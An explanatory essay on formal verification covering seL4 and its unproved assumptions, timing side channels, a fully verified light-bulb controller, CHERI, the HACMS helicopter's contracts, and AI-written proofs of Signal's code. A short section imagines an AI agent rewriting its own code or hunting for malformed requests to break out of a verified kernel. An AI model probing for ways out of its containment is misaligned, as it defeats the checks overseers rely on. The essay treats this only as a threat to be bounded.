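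The effort needed to verify later changes varied widely. One new request, which bundled several existing ones, took a day to write and less than a person-week to prove. Another feature, single-use rights to reply to a message, changed less than 5% of the code but broke so many invariants that verifying the kernel again took about a person-year. If effort grew only in proportion to size, the 11 person-years spent on seL4 would become 11,000 for a kernel a thousand times larger. The true figure would probably be higher, because each new invariant has to hold throughout the kernel.

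AI may change these figures. According to РБК-Україна's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ*, a Ukrainian news report, Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof showing that 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries do not crash under stated conditions. That is about 900 times the length of the seL4 proof, but the theorems are much weaker. seL4's correctness theorem implies that the kernel does not crash, and also establishes what it does in response to every request. The library proofs also rely on a simulated Linux environment, so they assume that the kernel underneath works correctly.

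### What the proof takes for granted

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the remaining assumptions. The processor's behavior has to match its formal model, and the start-up code has to leave the kernel in a correct initial state. About 340 lines of Arm assembly code, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel, have to be correct, as does the management of caches, the small fast memories that hold copies of recently used data.

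Two of these assumptions turned out to be false. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a bug that affected every earlier version on some 32-bit Arm systems, including verified ones. A program could crash the kernel by requesting cache maintenance on a page that was no longer in use. The theorem that the kernel never crashes was still true, because it assumed correct cache maintenance. The crash required rights that systems built with the Foundation's two standard frameworks don't give to their components, so many real systems were probably not exposed to it. A second bug let one virtual machine interfere with a processor register belonging to another. The proof had assumed that the kernel saves and restores registers correctly when it switches between programs.

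The next release, 17.0.0, followed an audit of code that the proofs don't cover, and the Foundation thanked Anthropic for reporting several of the issues. Similarly, random testing of the CompCert compiler found errors only in parts its proof didn't cover. The audit also suggests that capable attackers will turn to unverified code once the verified C code is no longer worth searching.

Of the proof's assumptions, the one about direct memory access matters most for AI. Many devices read and write memory without going through the processor, and a badly programmed one could overwrite the kernel. The proof assumes that such devices are absent or behave correctly. Processors can restrict them with a separate address-translation unit, but according to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, none of the proofs takes this unit into account. GPUs, which do most of the computation in AI, use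 direct memory access. Running a large model on a verified kernel would therefore require either a verified GPU driver or trust in the unverified driver and hardware.

Coverage also depends on the processor. The table combines the Foundation's list with later announcements. A dash means that neither the Foundation nor the research group lists a finished proof.

| Configuration | C code meets specification | Integrity | Confidentiality | Compiled program matches C |
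|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | Yes | – | – | – |
| 64-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | Yes | Yes | Yes, since 2026 | – |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V with real-time features | Yes, since 2026 | – | – | – |
| 64-bit x86, no hypervisor mode | Yes | – | – | – |

Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that someone who has downloaded seL4 does not necessarily have a verified kernel. The original proof also covered only a single processor core.

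seL4 can act as a hypervisor, a program that runs whole operating systems as guests. Cloud companies use hypervisors to keep their customers apart. Verifying this mode on 64-bit Arm took new proof techniques because, as Barry (2026) explained in a conference talk, a guest's data can stay in physical registers after the kernel has switched to another program. Hypervisor mode has no proof on x86, the processor family in most servers. Version 16.0.0 fixed a hole in the x86 version that let a malicious guest, working with the program that manages it, run its own code inside the kernel. A company called Neutrality is building Atoll, a cloud platform that it says will provide a mathematical proof of isolation between customers on ordinary hardware. Neutrality has to extend the existing proofs to do this, and the Foundation says that work is under way.

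### Leaks through time

The confidentiality theorem also assumes that the formal model includes every channel through which information can travel, but the Foundation says this is false. The proof covers channels in the kernel's stored data but not in the timing of events.

Program A can fill the processor's cache with its own data before program B runs. B then uses a secret number to choose which table entry to look up, and that lookup pushes some of A's data out of the cache. When A runs again, it times its own reads, and the slow one reveals which entry B used. A has read only its own memory, every access was legal, and the theorem about stored data still holds.

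Speculative execution makes such leaks worse. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions will come next, runs them early and discards the results if the prediction was wrong. But the discarded work leaves traces in the cache. In 2018 researchers disclosed several attacks that exploit these traces, including Meltdown, which mainly affected Intel processors. On those processors, a program could speculatively read kernel memory that was mapped into its address space but that it wasn't allowed to access, then recover the contents by timing memory accesses.

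The seL4 proof of 2009 includes the invariant that the kernel's memory is present in every program's address space. This kept the kernel from faulting on a missing page, and it was harmless as long as the processor enforced its memory permissions. On a processor with the Meltdown flaw, the same layout would expose the kernel's data to any program, even if every step of the proof were correct.

The seL4 researchers address timing leaks with time protection, which extends the idea of memory protection to the hardware that programs share. The kernel assigns different parts of the large shared cache to different programs. It clears the smaller components, which it can't divide, each time it switches between programs. Because clearing takes longer when there is more to clear, the kernel also pads every switch to a fixed length. Many processors offer no reliable way to clear all of these components,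 so time protection needs help from processor makers. The confidentiality proof still excludes timing channels. Hardware designers have also begun to prove security properties of processor designs. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Formal CHERI* (2022) describes this work for an Arm prototype that checks the bounds of memory accesses, but a correct design can still leak information through timing.

### An AI agent on a verified kernel

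Learning agents are hard to verify mainly because they change after the proof is finished. A kernel proof avoids this difficulty because its theorem doesn't depend on the agent's program. An agent can retrain itself, rewrite its own code or spend a month searching for a malformed request that breaks the kernel, and the same bound on its writes still applies. This is the clearest case so far of a guarantee that becomes more valuable as the system inside it becomes more capable, though only against attacks on the part that the proof covers.

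The more rights an agent holds, the weaker this bound is. seL4 controls access to memory pages and message channels, and its rules can't refer to customers, bank transfers or harmful emails. If an agent may send messages to a mail program, the kernel delivers them all alike, so the mail program has to enforce any rule about who may receive mail, and it needs its own proof. The language model that OpenAI accidentally trained with a reversed reward would have run on seL4 without violating integrity. An agent that can use only a scratch folder can do little damage but also little work, and people who want an agent to manage their files, money or servers have to give it the rights to do so.

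## One proof from processor to application: a verified embedded system

The seL4 proof relies on a formal model of the processor that readers have to trust. *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System* (Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues, 2021) verifies a much smaller system, including its processor design. The system receives commands over a network and switches a light bulb on or off. Its application, device drivers, compiler and processor are all defined mathematically in the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq), and a single machine-checked theorem covers them together.

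Erbsen and colleagues wanted to catch bugs that arise between layers, when two groups of developers make subtly different assumptions. Suppose a program shifts the number 1 left by 33 places on a 32-bit processor. A compiler writer might expect 0, because the 1 moves past the last of the 32 bits. But a processor that follows RISC-V, an open standard for the instructions a processor accepts, uses only the lowest five bits of the shift distance, so it shifts by one place and returns 2. The compiler writer and the processor designer could each prove their work correct against their own description of the instruction, and the machine would still give a wrong answer. If both proofs have to use the same description, one of them fails.

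### From the light bulb to the circuit

In *The Verified IoT Lightbulb*, Chlipala, Erbsen and colleagues (2020) report that they first built a working controller from ordinary parts, using a commercial RISC-V microcontroller and C code compiled with GCC, a standard compiler. They then replaced the hardware and the software separately with versions written in Coq, and showed that each worked with its conventional counterpart.

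The project's code repository, mit-plv's *bedrock2*, lists the verified layers. The application is written in bedrock2, a small C-like language whose only data type is the machine word. The application's proof shows that, whatever the network card delivers, the specification allows the program's trace, which is the list of values it reads from its devices and writes to them. For example, a trace might contain an "on" command from the network card followed by a signal to the relay that powers the bulb.

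The compiler breaks up compound expressions, assigns variables to registers, or to memory when the registers run out, chooses RISC-V instructions and encodes them as bytes. By its theorem, if every execution of the source program meets a requirement, then the compiled program also meets it, provided the machine starts in a suitable state. The application's guarantee satisfies the first of these conditions. The source language has no recursion, because its designers always want to prove that a program can't run out of stack space.

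The compiler's theorem in turn assumes that the machine follows a formal description of RISC-V, which executes one instruction at a time. The processor has a four-stage pipeline, so it begins an instruction before it has finished the previous one. Suppose a register holds 2, one instruction changes it to 5, and the next adds 1. A pipeline without safeguards would read the register too early and compute 3 instead of 6. The processor's proof rules out such errors for every sequence of instructions. The processor's designers had written their own hardware-oriented description of RISC-V, so a further proof shows that it matches the one the compiler uses.

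Write T(X) for the set of traces that X can produce, and G for the set that the specification allows. In slightly simplified form, the proofs establish that

T(source program) ⊆ G,

T(instruction set running the compiled bytes) ⊆ T(source program),

T(processor design running the compiled bytes) ⊆ T(instruction set running the compiled bytes),

and therefore that

T(processor design running the compiled bytes) ⊆ G.

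The controller runs forever, so the proof can't follow a run to its end. It relies on an invariant that holds when the machine starts, still holds after every step and implies that the trace so far is allowed. Finding one is awkward because the machine is usually halfway through compiled code, in a state that matches nothing in the source program. The invariant is that the machine will reach a matching state in a finite number of steps, at the end of a pass through the main loop.

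### Why the middle layers need no trust

The source language and the instruction set don't appear in the proof's conclusion. They are intermediate steps, like b in the argument that if a ≤ b and b ≤ c, then a ≤ c, which is valid whatever b is. If the description of RISC-V wrongly gave 0 as the result of shifting 1 by 33 places, a correct processor could not be proved to match it. If the processor had the same error, its proof would succeed, and the compiler's proof would have to account for the incorrect shift. The light bulb would still work as specified, although other people's RISC-V programs might not run properly on that chip.

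So to understand the theorem, a reader only has to study its two ends, the allowed traces and the hardware description. Erbsen's 2023 doctoral thesis, *Foundational Integration Verification of Diverse Software and Hardware Components*, recommends this as general practice because it is very hard to specify a component correctly in isolation. The thesis describes the whole line of research as the work of several people over several years.

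Joining the layers took effort because different subteams had designed them separately. Loow, Kumar and colleagues (2019) had a similar experience in an earlier project, which ran a verified compiler on a verified processor. They had to make minor changes to satisfy the assumptions of the compiler's theorem. Sometimes a layer lacks something the layer above depends on. The cores verified in *Kami*, the paper on the hardware language behind the light bulb's processor, implement only RISC-V's base integer instructions, which don't include multiplication. When a program uses a missing instruction, the processor can interrupt it and run a routine that does the instruction in software. Gruetter, Bourgeat and Chlipala proved such a routine correct in *Verifying Software Emulation of an Unsupported Hardware Instruction*. This is difficult because the routine must not disturb anything the interrupted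 program was using.

A larger proof, *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level to verify the xv6* (2026), connects xv6, a small Unix-like kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly, to a formal model of RISC-V. AI agents did the verification work in 102 days and found 11 bugs in xv6. They also found one bug in the RISC-V model, which is the interface between the software and the processor, and one in the tool that translates the model into Lean. The proof doesn't extend to a processor design, so the model remains in the trusted base.

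The statement of a theorem can also be so long that mistakes in it are hard to spot. One of the xv6 theorems limits what may appear on the screen when a user types any series of "echo" commands, which repeat the words that follow them. Written out in full, its statement has 630 definitions and 4,627 lines, about 70% of the length of the kernel.

### What the light-bulb theorem leaves out

The final theorem is that if the processor design starts with the compiled bytes in its memory, the values exchanged with devices so far form an allowed trace at every moment, whatever arrives from the network card. This is a safety property. A processor that froze at start-up would satisfy it, because an empty trace contains nothing forbidden. The trace records the order of events but not their timing, so a bulb that came on an hour late would still meet the specification.

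The team did not verify the network card. If the card garbles a packet and turns "off" into "on", the bulb lights up but the theorem is still true, because it is about the values that the processor receives. The system also depends on other tools to correctly translate the processor design into a standard hardware language and then into the configuration of an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange. In the physical chip, a manufacturing fault or an unstable voltage can change a 0 into a 1. Engineers have to handle such faults by testing chips and adding redundancy, since a proof about the design does not apply to a damaged chip.

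Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues (2024) strengthened the software side in *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server*. Their server opens a garage door by flipping one bit when it receives a properly authenticated message. The specification is written in terms of machine code, network packets and the mathematics of elliptic curves, on which the authentication is based. They proved that the server does respond, rather than freezing, and that its memory use stays within a fixed limit. They used very different methods for different parts, including computer algebra and step-by-step proofs in Coq, and their productivity varied widely between them. The only verification tool a reader has to trust is Coq's small proof checker.

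However, this theorem covers only the software, down to machine code, so it again assumes that the processor is correct. It also can't show that the cryptography is hard to break. A server that meets the specification will still open the door for someone who has stolen the key.

### Hardware that checks every pointer

Nobody is going to write proofs for most of the C code in use, but CHERI, an extension to processor instruction sets, gives such code a weaker guarantee without them. An ordinary pointer is a number that identifies a place in memory, and a program can use arithmetic to make it point somewhere else. CHERI replaces pointers with capabilities, which also include bounds and permissions that the processor checks at every use. If a program tries to read address 1,016 through a capability for a 16-byte buffer at addresses 1,000 to 1,015, the processor stops it.

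This prevents a program from reading or writing beyond an object's bounds and from creating a pointer from an ordinary number. Heartbleed was an out-of-bounds read. An attacker sent a short message but claimed it was long, and the server copied back whatever lay next to it in memory. With tight bounds on the buffer, the server would have stopped instead of leaking data. But bounds alone don't catch a program that uses memory after freeing it, unless other software also revokes the old capabilities. They also don't catch an overflow from one field into the next within an object, unless the compiler sets separate bounds for each field. And they don't stop a program from sending the wrong customer's data from a buffer it is allowed to read.

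This works only if a program can't widen its own bounds. The proof about the Arm prototype mentioned in the previous section establishes this for the instruction set. Whatever code runs, it can't gain access beyond what it could already reach until control passes to another protected part of the system. Because the theorem is about the instructions, it applies even to programs that nobody has examined.

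The processor must also implement those instructions correctly. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) presents the first comprehensive proof of this for a RISC-V processor that stores capabilities in compressed form. Compression saves space but makes the bounds of large objects coarser. If bounds can only fall on multiples of 16, for instance, a 1,000-byte object that starts at address 0 gets a limit of 1,008, and the software has to leave the extra 8 bytes empty. The Arm proof and this one cover different instruction sets, so they don't combine into one theorem as the light bulb's proofs do.

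### From a light bulb to an AI accelerator

The light bulb's processor has about 40 kinds of instruction. One Nvidia Blackwell GPU has 208 billion transistors, and an AI data centre connects thousands of these chips to other processors, memory and network equipment.

Verifying an AI accelerator is easier than its number of transistors suggests, though, because much of the chip consists of copies of the same circuit. Many designs multiply matrices on a grid of identical cells, each of which multiplies two numbers, adds the result to a running total and passes data to its neighbours. *TensorLift* (2026) describes a tool that proves one cell correct in about 25 milliseconds, and the result applies to every cell in a grid of any size. Even checking all 16,384 cells of a 128 × 128 grid separately would take only about seven minutes. Similarly, *Kami* contains a single proof for ordinary processors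 that covers systems with any number of cores.

Moving data in and out of the grid in the right order is harder. *TensorLift* has proofs for the basic data-movement operations, but its developers only tested longer sequences of them, by comparing the results with a simulator's.

A more basic obstacle is the lack of a shared formal description of what the accelerator does, without which nobody can prove that a compiler uses it correctly. *Verification of Compiler-to-Accelerator Mappings for Machine Learning Accelerators* (2026) reports that, as far as its authors know, only one project has published such descriptions for machine-learning hardware. They tested their method on two of that project's designs, one for speech recognition and one for image-processing networks. While verifying the second, they noticed that the existing compiler never used a setting that adds new results to the previous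 ones. If another program left that setting on, a result that should be 7 would come out as 12 when the previous result was 5. A compiler's contract therefore has to mention even the settings that the compiler doesn't use.

TensorLift extracts the missing description from the hardware design. Any bug in the design will also appear in the description, but this flaw is much less serious in a joined proof, because the proof of a compiler that relied on the correct behaviour would then fail. The method also needs the source of the design, which makers of commercial AI chips seldom publish.

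Commercial processors were difficult to verify long before AI accelerators became common. Slides by Ploix (2026) reproduce an older abstract from the chip designer Arm that attributes the difficulty to the size of the designs and their specifications, the shortage of verification experts and the need to catch bugs early enough to justify the expense. AI may ease the shortage of experts. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) claims a chain from a mathematical theorem through a verified compiler to a chip design ready for manufacture, built in seven days. The compiler accounts for 5,067 lines of Lean, and AI agents wrote 22,679 lines of hardware description. This is the developers' own account, and they call the design modest. They state their verification link by link, so a reader has to check that each link's conclusion is the next one's assumption, whereas Coq checked this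 in the light-bulb project.

The British research agency ARIA is funding tools to reduce the effort such proofs require. In the programme document, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that this effort has historically scaled poorly with system size, and expects AI to change this. In May 2026 the document still listed processor designs, and firmware verified against hardware models, as examples of what the programme might take on.

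## The HACMS helicopter: guarantees assembled from components

In the light-bulb project, every layer of the stack had a proof. An aircraft also has parts that work side by side, such as a radio, a camera and a flight controller, and verifying all of them would cost too much. The second premise of the 2015 argument is that guarantees about parts like these extend to the whole. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* cites DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme as one of the recent advances in verification that made this plausible.

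HACMS was still under way at the time. The avionics company Rockwell Collins led the team that worked on aircraft, and its final report, *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017), dates the project from August 2012 to April 2017. The team developed its methods on a small quadcopter. Boeing engineers then applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself but has room for two pilots.

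### Attacks before and after

DARPA hired professional attackers, the Red Team, to test each vehicle. According to *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), the attackers had all the source code and design documents but no physical access, and the programme assumed that the hardware was correct. They first spent six weeks attacking the original vehicles. They connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that the Red Team broke into the helicopter's original software in less than an hour. The weak points were configuration and memory faults involving third-party components.

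In the first phase, the researchers replaced most of the quadcopter's software with code written in Ivory, a new language that rules out memory errors such as buffer overflows. They proved that the new system was free of such errors and that it dropped every malformed or unauthenticated message. They also proved that any valid message that reached the quadcopter would eventually have its effect on the motors. The Red Team spent another six weeks trying to break in and could not.

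For a harder test in the second phase, the researchers added a second computer running the seL4 kernel, with a camera program inside an ordinary, unverified copy of Linux. They then gave the Red Team full administrator rights within Linux. The attackers destroyed the camera program mid-flight, but they couldn't get out of their partition or disrupt the flight.

In February 2017 the helicopter flew with a safety pilot on board while malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. The pilot never touched the controls. According to the seL4 project's website, DARPA took the quadcopter to the hacker convention DEF CON in 2021 and invited people to steal it, and nobody managed to.

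These results show that the redesign worked, but not how much of the improvement came from proof. The original quadcopter's radio traffic was unencrypted, so any competent authentication would have made the first hijacking much harder. The Linux test is better evidence for the value of proof, because the attackers already controlled a program on the same computer and the kernel's isolation was their main obstacle. Even so, six weeks of searching by experts cannot rule out flaws that a better searcher might have found.

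### What stayed unverified

The helicopter's mission computer originally ran 87,000 lines of C++ on Linux. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, a 2018 article by developers of seL4, gives a simplified account of how Boeing's engineers moved this software to seL4. The engineers first ran it unchanged in a virtual machine on seL4, which added no security by itself. They then split it into several virtual machines with narrow channels between them. Finally, they rewrote the communication, cryptography and mission-management code to run directly on seL4, and left the camera software in Linux.

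The helicopter's flight computer kept VxWorks, a commercial operating system with no proof of correctness. The team accepted this because the mission computer separated the flight computer from the outside world. Most of the tool that assembled the final system also had no proof. Ivory prevents memory errors, but a program written in it can still behave incorrectly.

Public claims about the project were sometimes stronger than this. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) quotes Darren Cofer of Rockwell Collins as saying the team had proofs that its systems contained no vulnerabilities an attacker could exploit. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* more carefully acknowledges that the tools did not yet provide an overall proof of security, and that the argument from the proved isolation to the security of the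 whole aircraft was still informal.

### How contracts combine

The formal version of that step uses contracts. A component's contract consists of an assumption about its inputs and surroundings and a guarantee about its behaviour. The basic rule for combining them, known as assume-guarantee reasoning, is that

if A guarantees g under a, and B guarantees h under g, then A and B together guarantee h under a.

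Consider a simplified path from the ground station to the motors. The ground station attaches a code to each command, which it computes with a secret key. Let a be the assumption that nobody else can produce a valid code. The three components have these contracts:

- The radio link passes on packets of at most 256 bytes, whatever arrives over the air.
- The message filter forwards only commands that the ground station issued, if a holds and no packet is longer than 256 bytes.
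- The flight controller moves the motors only as the ground station commanded, if it receives only commands that the ground station issued.

The radio's guarantee satisfies the filter's assumption about length, and the filter's guarantee satisfies the controller's assumption. The only remaining assumption is a, so if a holds, no forged command moves the motors, and nobody had to analyse the three programs together. If an update later lets the radio pass on 512-byte packets, the engineers know that the argument fails at the filter's assumption about length. The guarantee doesn't cover a recorded command that an attacker plays back, because that command isn't forged. To stop replays, the filter needs a further guarantee.

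The real aircraft's designers assumed that attackers might take over the radio component, so they built the filter to reject anything a compromised radio could inject. Designing a filter with fewer assumptions about other components is harder, but it leaves fewer of those components to verify.

The rule also requires that components affect one another only through the channels in the model. If the camera program could send commands directly to the flight controller, a forged command could reach the motors even if all three contracts were true of the programs separately. The HACMS team therefore needed seL4, whose integrity theorem rules out such unmodeled channels between programs on the mission computer.

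The team checked the helicopter's contracts with AGREE, a tool that tries to prove a system's contract from the contracts of its parts. If it fails, it produces a scenario in which the system breaks its guarantee. They used it on the protocol that lets several ground stations, each with its own level of authority, share control of one aircraft. One guarantee was that a navigation command gets through only when the current level is 4. AGREE takes the contracts of the smallest parts as given, and Cofer and colleagues allow engineers to establish those by testing, so a theorem about the whole aircraft can depend on a test of one component.

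### Circular assumptions

Sometimes two components depend on each other. Suppose the filter must never forward a "motors off" command during flight, and it relies on the controller's reports of whether the aircraft is flying. Those reports are accurate unless someone switches the motors off in flight, which cuts the power to the controller's sensors. Let p mean that the filter never forwards that command in flight, and q that the reports are always accurate. The filter's contract is "if q, then p", and the controller's is "if p, then q".

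The two contracts don't prove that p and q are true, because both contracts also hold when p and q are both false. Suppose the controller reports a landing that hasn't happened, the filter forwards the command, and the loss of power explains the bad report. Each component still satisfies its contract, because the other has violated the assumption that contract depends on.

Engineers can repair the argument by going through time step by step. Let p(t) and q(t) be the same statements about step t alone. The engineers now prove that both hold at step 0, when the aircraft is on the ground, and that for every later step

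if q held at all steps before t, then p(t);

if p held at all steps before t, then q(t).

If p or q ever failed, there would be a first step at which one did. Both held at every earlier step, so the two contracts guarantee that both hold at this step too, which is a contradiction. Therefore p and q always hold. The false landing report is no longer possible, because it would need an earlier failure to cause it.

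This works only for safety properties, where a failure happens at a definite moment. Suppose each of two components is guaranteed to send a message eventually if the other does. Both can wait forever without violating either guarantee, and there is no first step at which anything went wrong.

The assumption also has to be realistic. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) uses contracts that must hold at every time step. It shows that a toy component meets its consistency requirement if no component of its kind ever aborts, an assumption it makes only to demonstrate the method.

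### Properties that combine badly

A rule against forged commands is easy to extend to the whole aircraft because it concerns the routes commands take to the motors. If every route goes through the filter, verifying the filter and the routes is enough, however many other components there are.

Timing is harder to guarantee because components share resources. Suppose the radio takes at most 5 milliseconds, the filter 10 and the controller 10, and a command must take effect within 30. The total is at most 25 if each component gets a processor as soon as it needs one. If a camera program can occupy the filter's processor for 20 milliseconds first, the total can rise to 45. Each contract therefore must include a share of processor time, and a new component can break the timing of components that nobody has changed. The quadcopter theorem showed only that valid commands would take effect eventually.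 For the helicopter, the Rockwell Collins report describes contracts with scheduling constraints and a maximum delay.

A system can leak a secret even if no component leaks it on its own. Suppose one component tosses a coin and publishes a secret bit, reversed if the coin landed heads. Another component publishes the result of the toss. Either output alone looks like a fair coin toss and reveals nothing about the secret, but anyone who sees both can work out the bit.

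Some goals apply to the whole aircraft and are not in any component's contract. Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised user may issue any command, even one that destroys the aircraft, so a genuine order to fly into forbidden airspace would satisfy every contract above. In the final phase, the team added a verified monitor that overrides other software to keep the aircraft inside a set area. This one component could guarantee a goal for the whole aircraft because position is easy to measure and a boundary is easy to define.

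According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the HACMS method covers only properties that the arrangement of components enforces. It becomes less useful if that arrangement changes during operation, or if a property depends on too many trusted components or on very large ones. If a property depended on an AI model's judgement, the model would be a very large trusted component.

### Bugs at the edge of the proof

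In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) report 16 bugs in three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of data consistent across several computers. Most of these bugs also came from wrong assumptions between components. Eleven of the 16 were in the layer that connects the verified code to the network and operating system, three were in the verification tools and two were in the specifications.

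In Chapar, for example, the verified algorithm assumed that the network delivers messages reliably. The servers used UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or repeat messages, so a repeated old update could overwrite a newer one. The algorithm had a correct contract, but no component guaranteed its assumption. In Verdi, a function generated from verified code could crash by running out of stack memory, which the proof didn't model. The designers of the light bulb's language had excluded recursion to prevent this kind of crash.

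The tool bugs were more alarming. IronFleet's build tool reported success if the prover crashed, so it could accept any program. One specification bug is disputed. IronFleet's specification did not require each request to take effect only once, and the program still passed verification after Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable that feature. The developers already knew about the omission and did not consider it a bug.

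The researchers spent more than eight months on the study and found no errors in the protocols, the most intricate part of such systems, despite looking specifically for them. A year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because the verified systems were small research prototypes with few users. IronFleet, which had the least unverified code of the three, had no bugs in its connecting layer. The researchers recommend testing that layer heavily, because it usually has only a few hundred lines of code. Their test kit detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

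### Contracts for components that learn

According to Fisher in *Formal Methods at Scale*, the success of HACMS led to a clause in a US defence act requiring the Department of Defense to study HACMS's methods. Some HACMS researchers have since worked on automating these methods so that engineers can check a design as they develop it. Other recent work extends contracts to systems with AI components.

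*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that contracts are particularly important for such systems because a faithful model of the whole is generally too complex to build and verify. It also warns that contracts fail if the interface between two components changes the meaning of the data. For example, a vision component might report "clear" when it has detected no obstacle, while the planner treats "clear" as meaning that there is no obstacle. Both components could meet their contracts as their developers understood them, and the vehicle could still hit an undetected obstacle.

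Often nobody can prove that a neural network always satisfies its contract, so *ScenicProver* (2025) works with the probability that a run of the system satisfies a contract. The guarantee becomes weaker as components are combined. If each of ten components satisfies its contract in 99% of runs, the chance that all ten do so in the same run could be as low as 90%. A high probability can also be misleading, because the paper counts a contract as satisfied whenever its assumption is false. If 95% of runs took place at night, a vision component that assumes daylight would score at least 95%, even if it failed in every daytime run.

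For components that keep learning, *Bounded Coupled AI Learning Dynamics in Tri-Hierarchical Drone Swarms* (2026) also requires a contract to hold throughout the learning process, and introduces a "contract robustness margin" for this purpose. Suppose the planner can tolerate a position error of one metre, the vision component's error is now at most 0.6 metres, and each update can add at most 0.1 metres. The component can go through four updates and still keep its contract. Before a fifth, someone has to measure the error again or prove a tighter limit on how much error an update can add.

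## The Signal code: proofs written by AI

The helicopter's engineers verified only the most important parts, because proofs took so much expert labour. On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that AI agents had taken four weeks to write proofs about libsignal, which is far more widely used than the helicopter's software. This library encrypts messages in the chat app Signal. WhatsApp and Google Messages use the same protocol, the set of rules by which two phones agree on keys and encrypt what they send. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes the results as the first proofs to connect the security guarantees of a widely used cryptographic protocol to its unmodified code.

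If agents could do this routinely, that would largely answer the concern in *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* that verification might be too expensive when it matters.

### Four security properties

Suppose Alice writes to Bob while his phone is off. His phone has already uploaded some public keys to Signal's server. Alice's phone combines them with its own keys to compute a secret, which Bob's phone can also compute later but the server can't. This handshake, PQXDH, includes a step meant to resist quantum computers.

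After the handshake, the keys keep changing. In simplified form, both phones hold a chain key kᵢ and compute

mᵢ = H(kᵢ, 1) and kᵢ₊₁ = H(kᵢ, 2),

where H is a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The phones use mᵢ to encrypt message i, then delete both mᵢ and kᵢ. A thief who copies k₅ from Alice's phone can compute k₆ and k₇ but not k₄, so her earlier messages stay secret. Cryptographers call this forward secrecy.

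To lock the thief out again, the phones regularly exchange fresh random values and mix the result into the chain. A thief who no longer has access to either phone can't compute the new keys, a property called post-compromise security. Signal's current scheme for changing keys, the Triple Ratchet, also mixes in secrets from a post-quantum exchange.

DeepMind's agents proved both properties. They also proved handshake secrecy, meaning that an attacker on the network can't learn the shared secret, and authentication, meaning that any message Bob's phone accepts as Alice's came from her.

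These properties have limits even in theory. Libnanews' *Signal* notes that changing keys doesn't help against an intruder who keeps access to the phone's secrets, and that authentication in PQXDH still depends on a classical assumption. An attacker with a powerful enough quantum computer might therefore be able to impersonate Bob, even if they couldn't read a handshake recorded years earlier.

### From the protocol to the machine code

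DeepMind's researchers first worked with several AI models to translate Signal's security goals into Lean. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), human experts reviewed every specification. Agents also wrote a formal description of AArch64, the instruction set of 64-bit Arm processors. The description covers registers, memory and the requests a Linux program makes to the kernel. Other agents, running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon model, then wrote the proofs.

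The argument has two parts:

- If the basic cryptographic functions are secure, the protocol has the four properties.
- If those functions meet their contracts, the compiled program carries out the protocol.

Together they imply that the compiled program has the four properties, as long as the assumptions about the cryptographic functions hold.

For the protocol, the researchers used two standard kinds of proof. A symbolic proof treats encryption as a perfect lock. The attacker can intercept, replay and recombine messages, but can open one only with the right key. A computational proof allows any attack that a program can carry out in a limited time, and puts a bound on its chance of success. A typical bound has the form

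Pr[attack succeeds] ≤ n · ε,

where n is the number of key updates and ε is the attacker's best chance of breaking the cryptography in one update. If n is about a million, or 2²⁰, and ε is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the bound is 2⁻⁸⁰. Nobody has proved that ε is this small for any practical cryptographic function. Cryptographers believe it because many people have tried to break these functions and failed.

Most of the work went into the machine code. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports 1.2 million lines of Lean for the protocol and 5.3 million for the machine code. Because the proof covers the machine code, it does not rely on the compiler being correct, and a compiler bug that broke one of the properties would have made the proof fail.

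Accounts of the proof's size differ. The web description of DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives "over three million lines", while ETV Bharat's summary gives over six million. The paper's figure of about 6.5 million matches the breakdown in Tom's Hardware. Length is a poor measure of a proof's value, because a shorter proof of the same theorem would be worth just as much.

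A more useful figure is the roughly 26,000 lines of specifications and machine description that the proofs rest on, about three times the length of the seL4 kernel's C code. Someone checking 100 lines an hour would need 260 hours, or more than six working weeks, to read them all once.

### Why the agents don't have to be trusted

Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone given 83 and 97 can check them with one multiplication, no matter who found them or how. Lean proofs work the same way. Lean's kernel is a small program that checks every step of a proof against fixed rules. If an agent makes up a step that breaks those rules, the kernel rejects the proof.

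Other people can rerun the check, including with different checkers. The slides *signal shot pre launch*, posted by Lean's creator Leo de Moura, compare this to how a secure protocol avoids any single point of failure.

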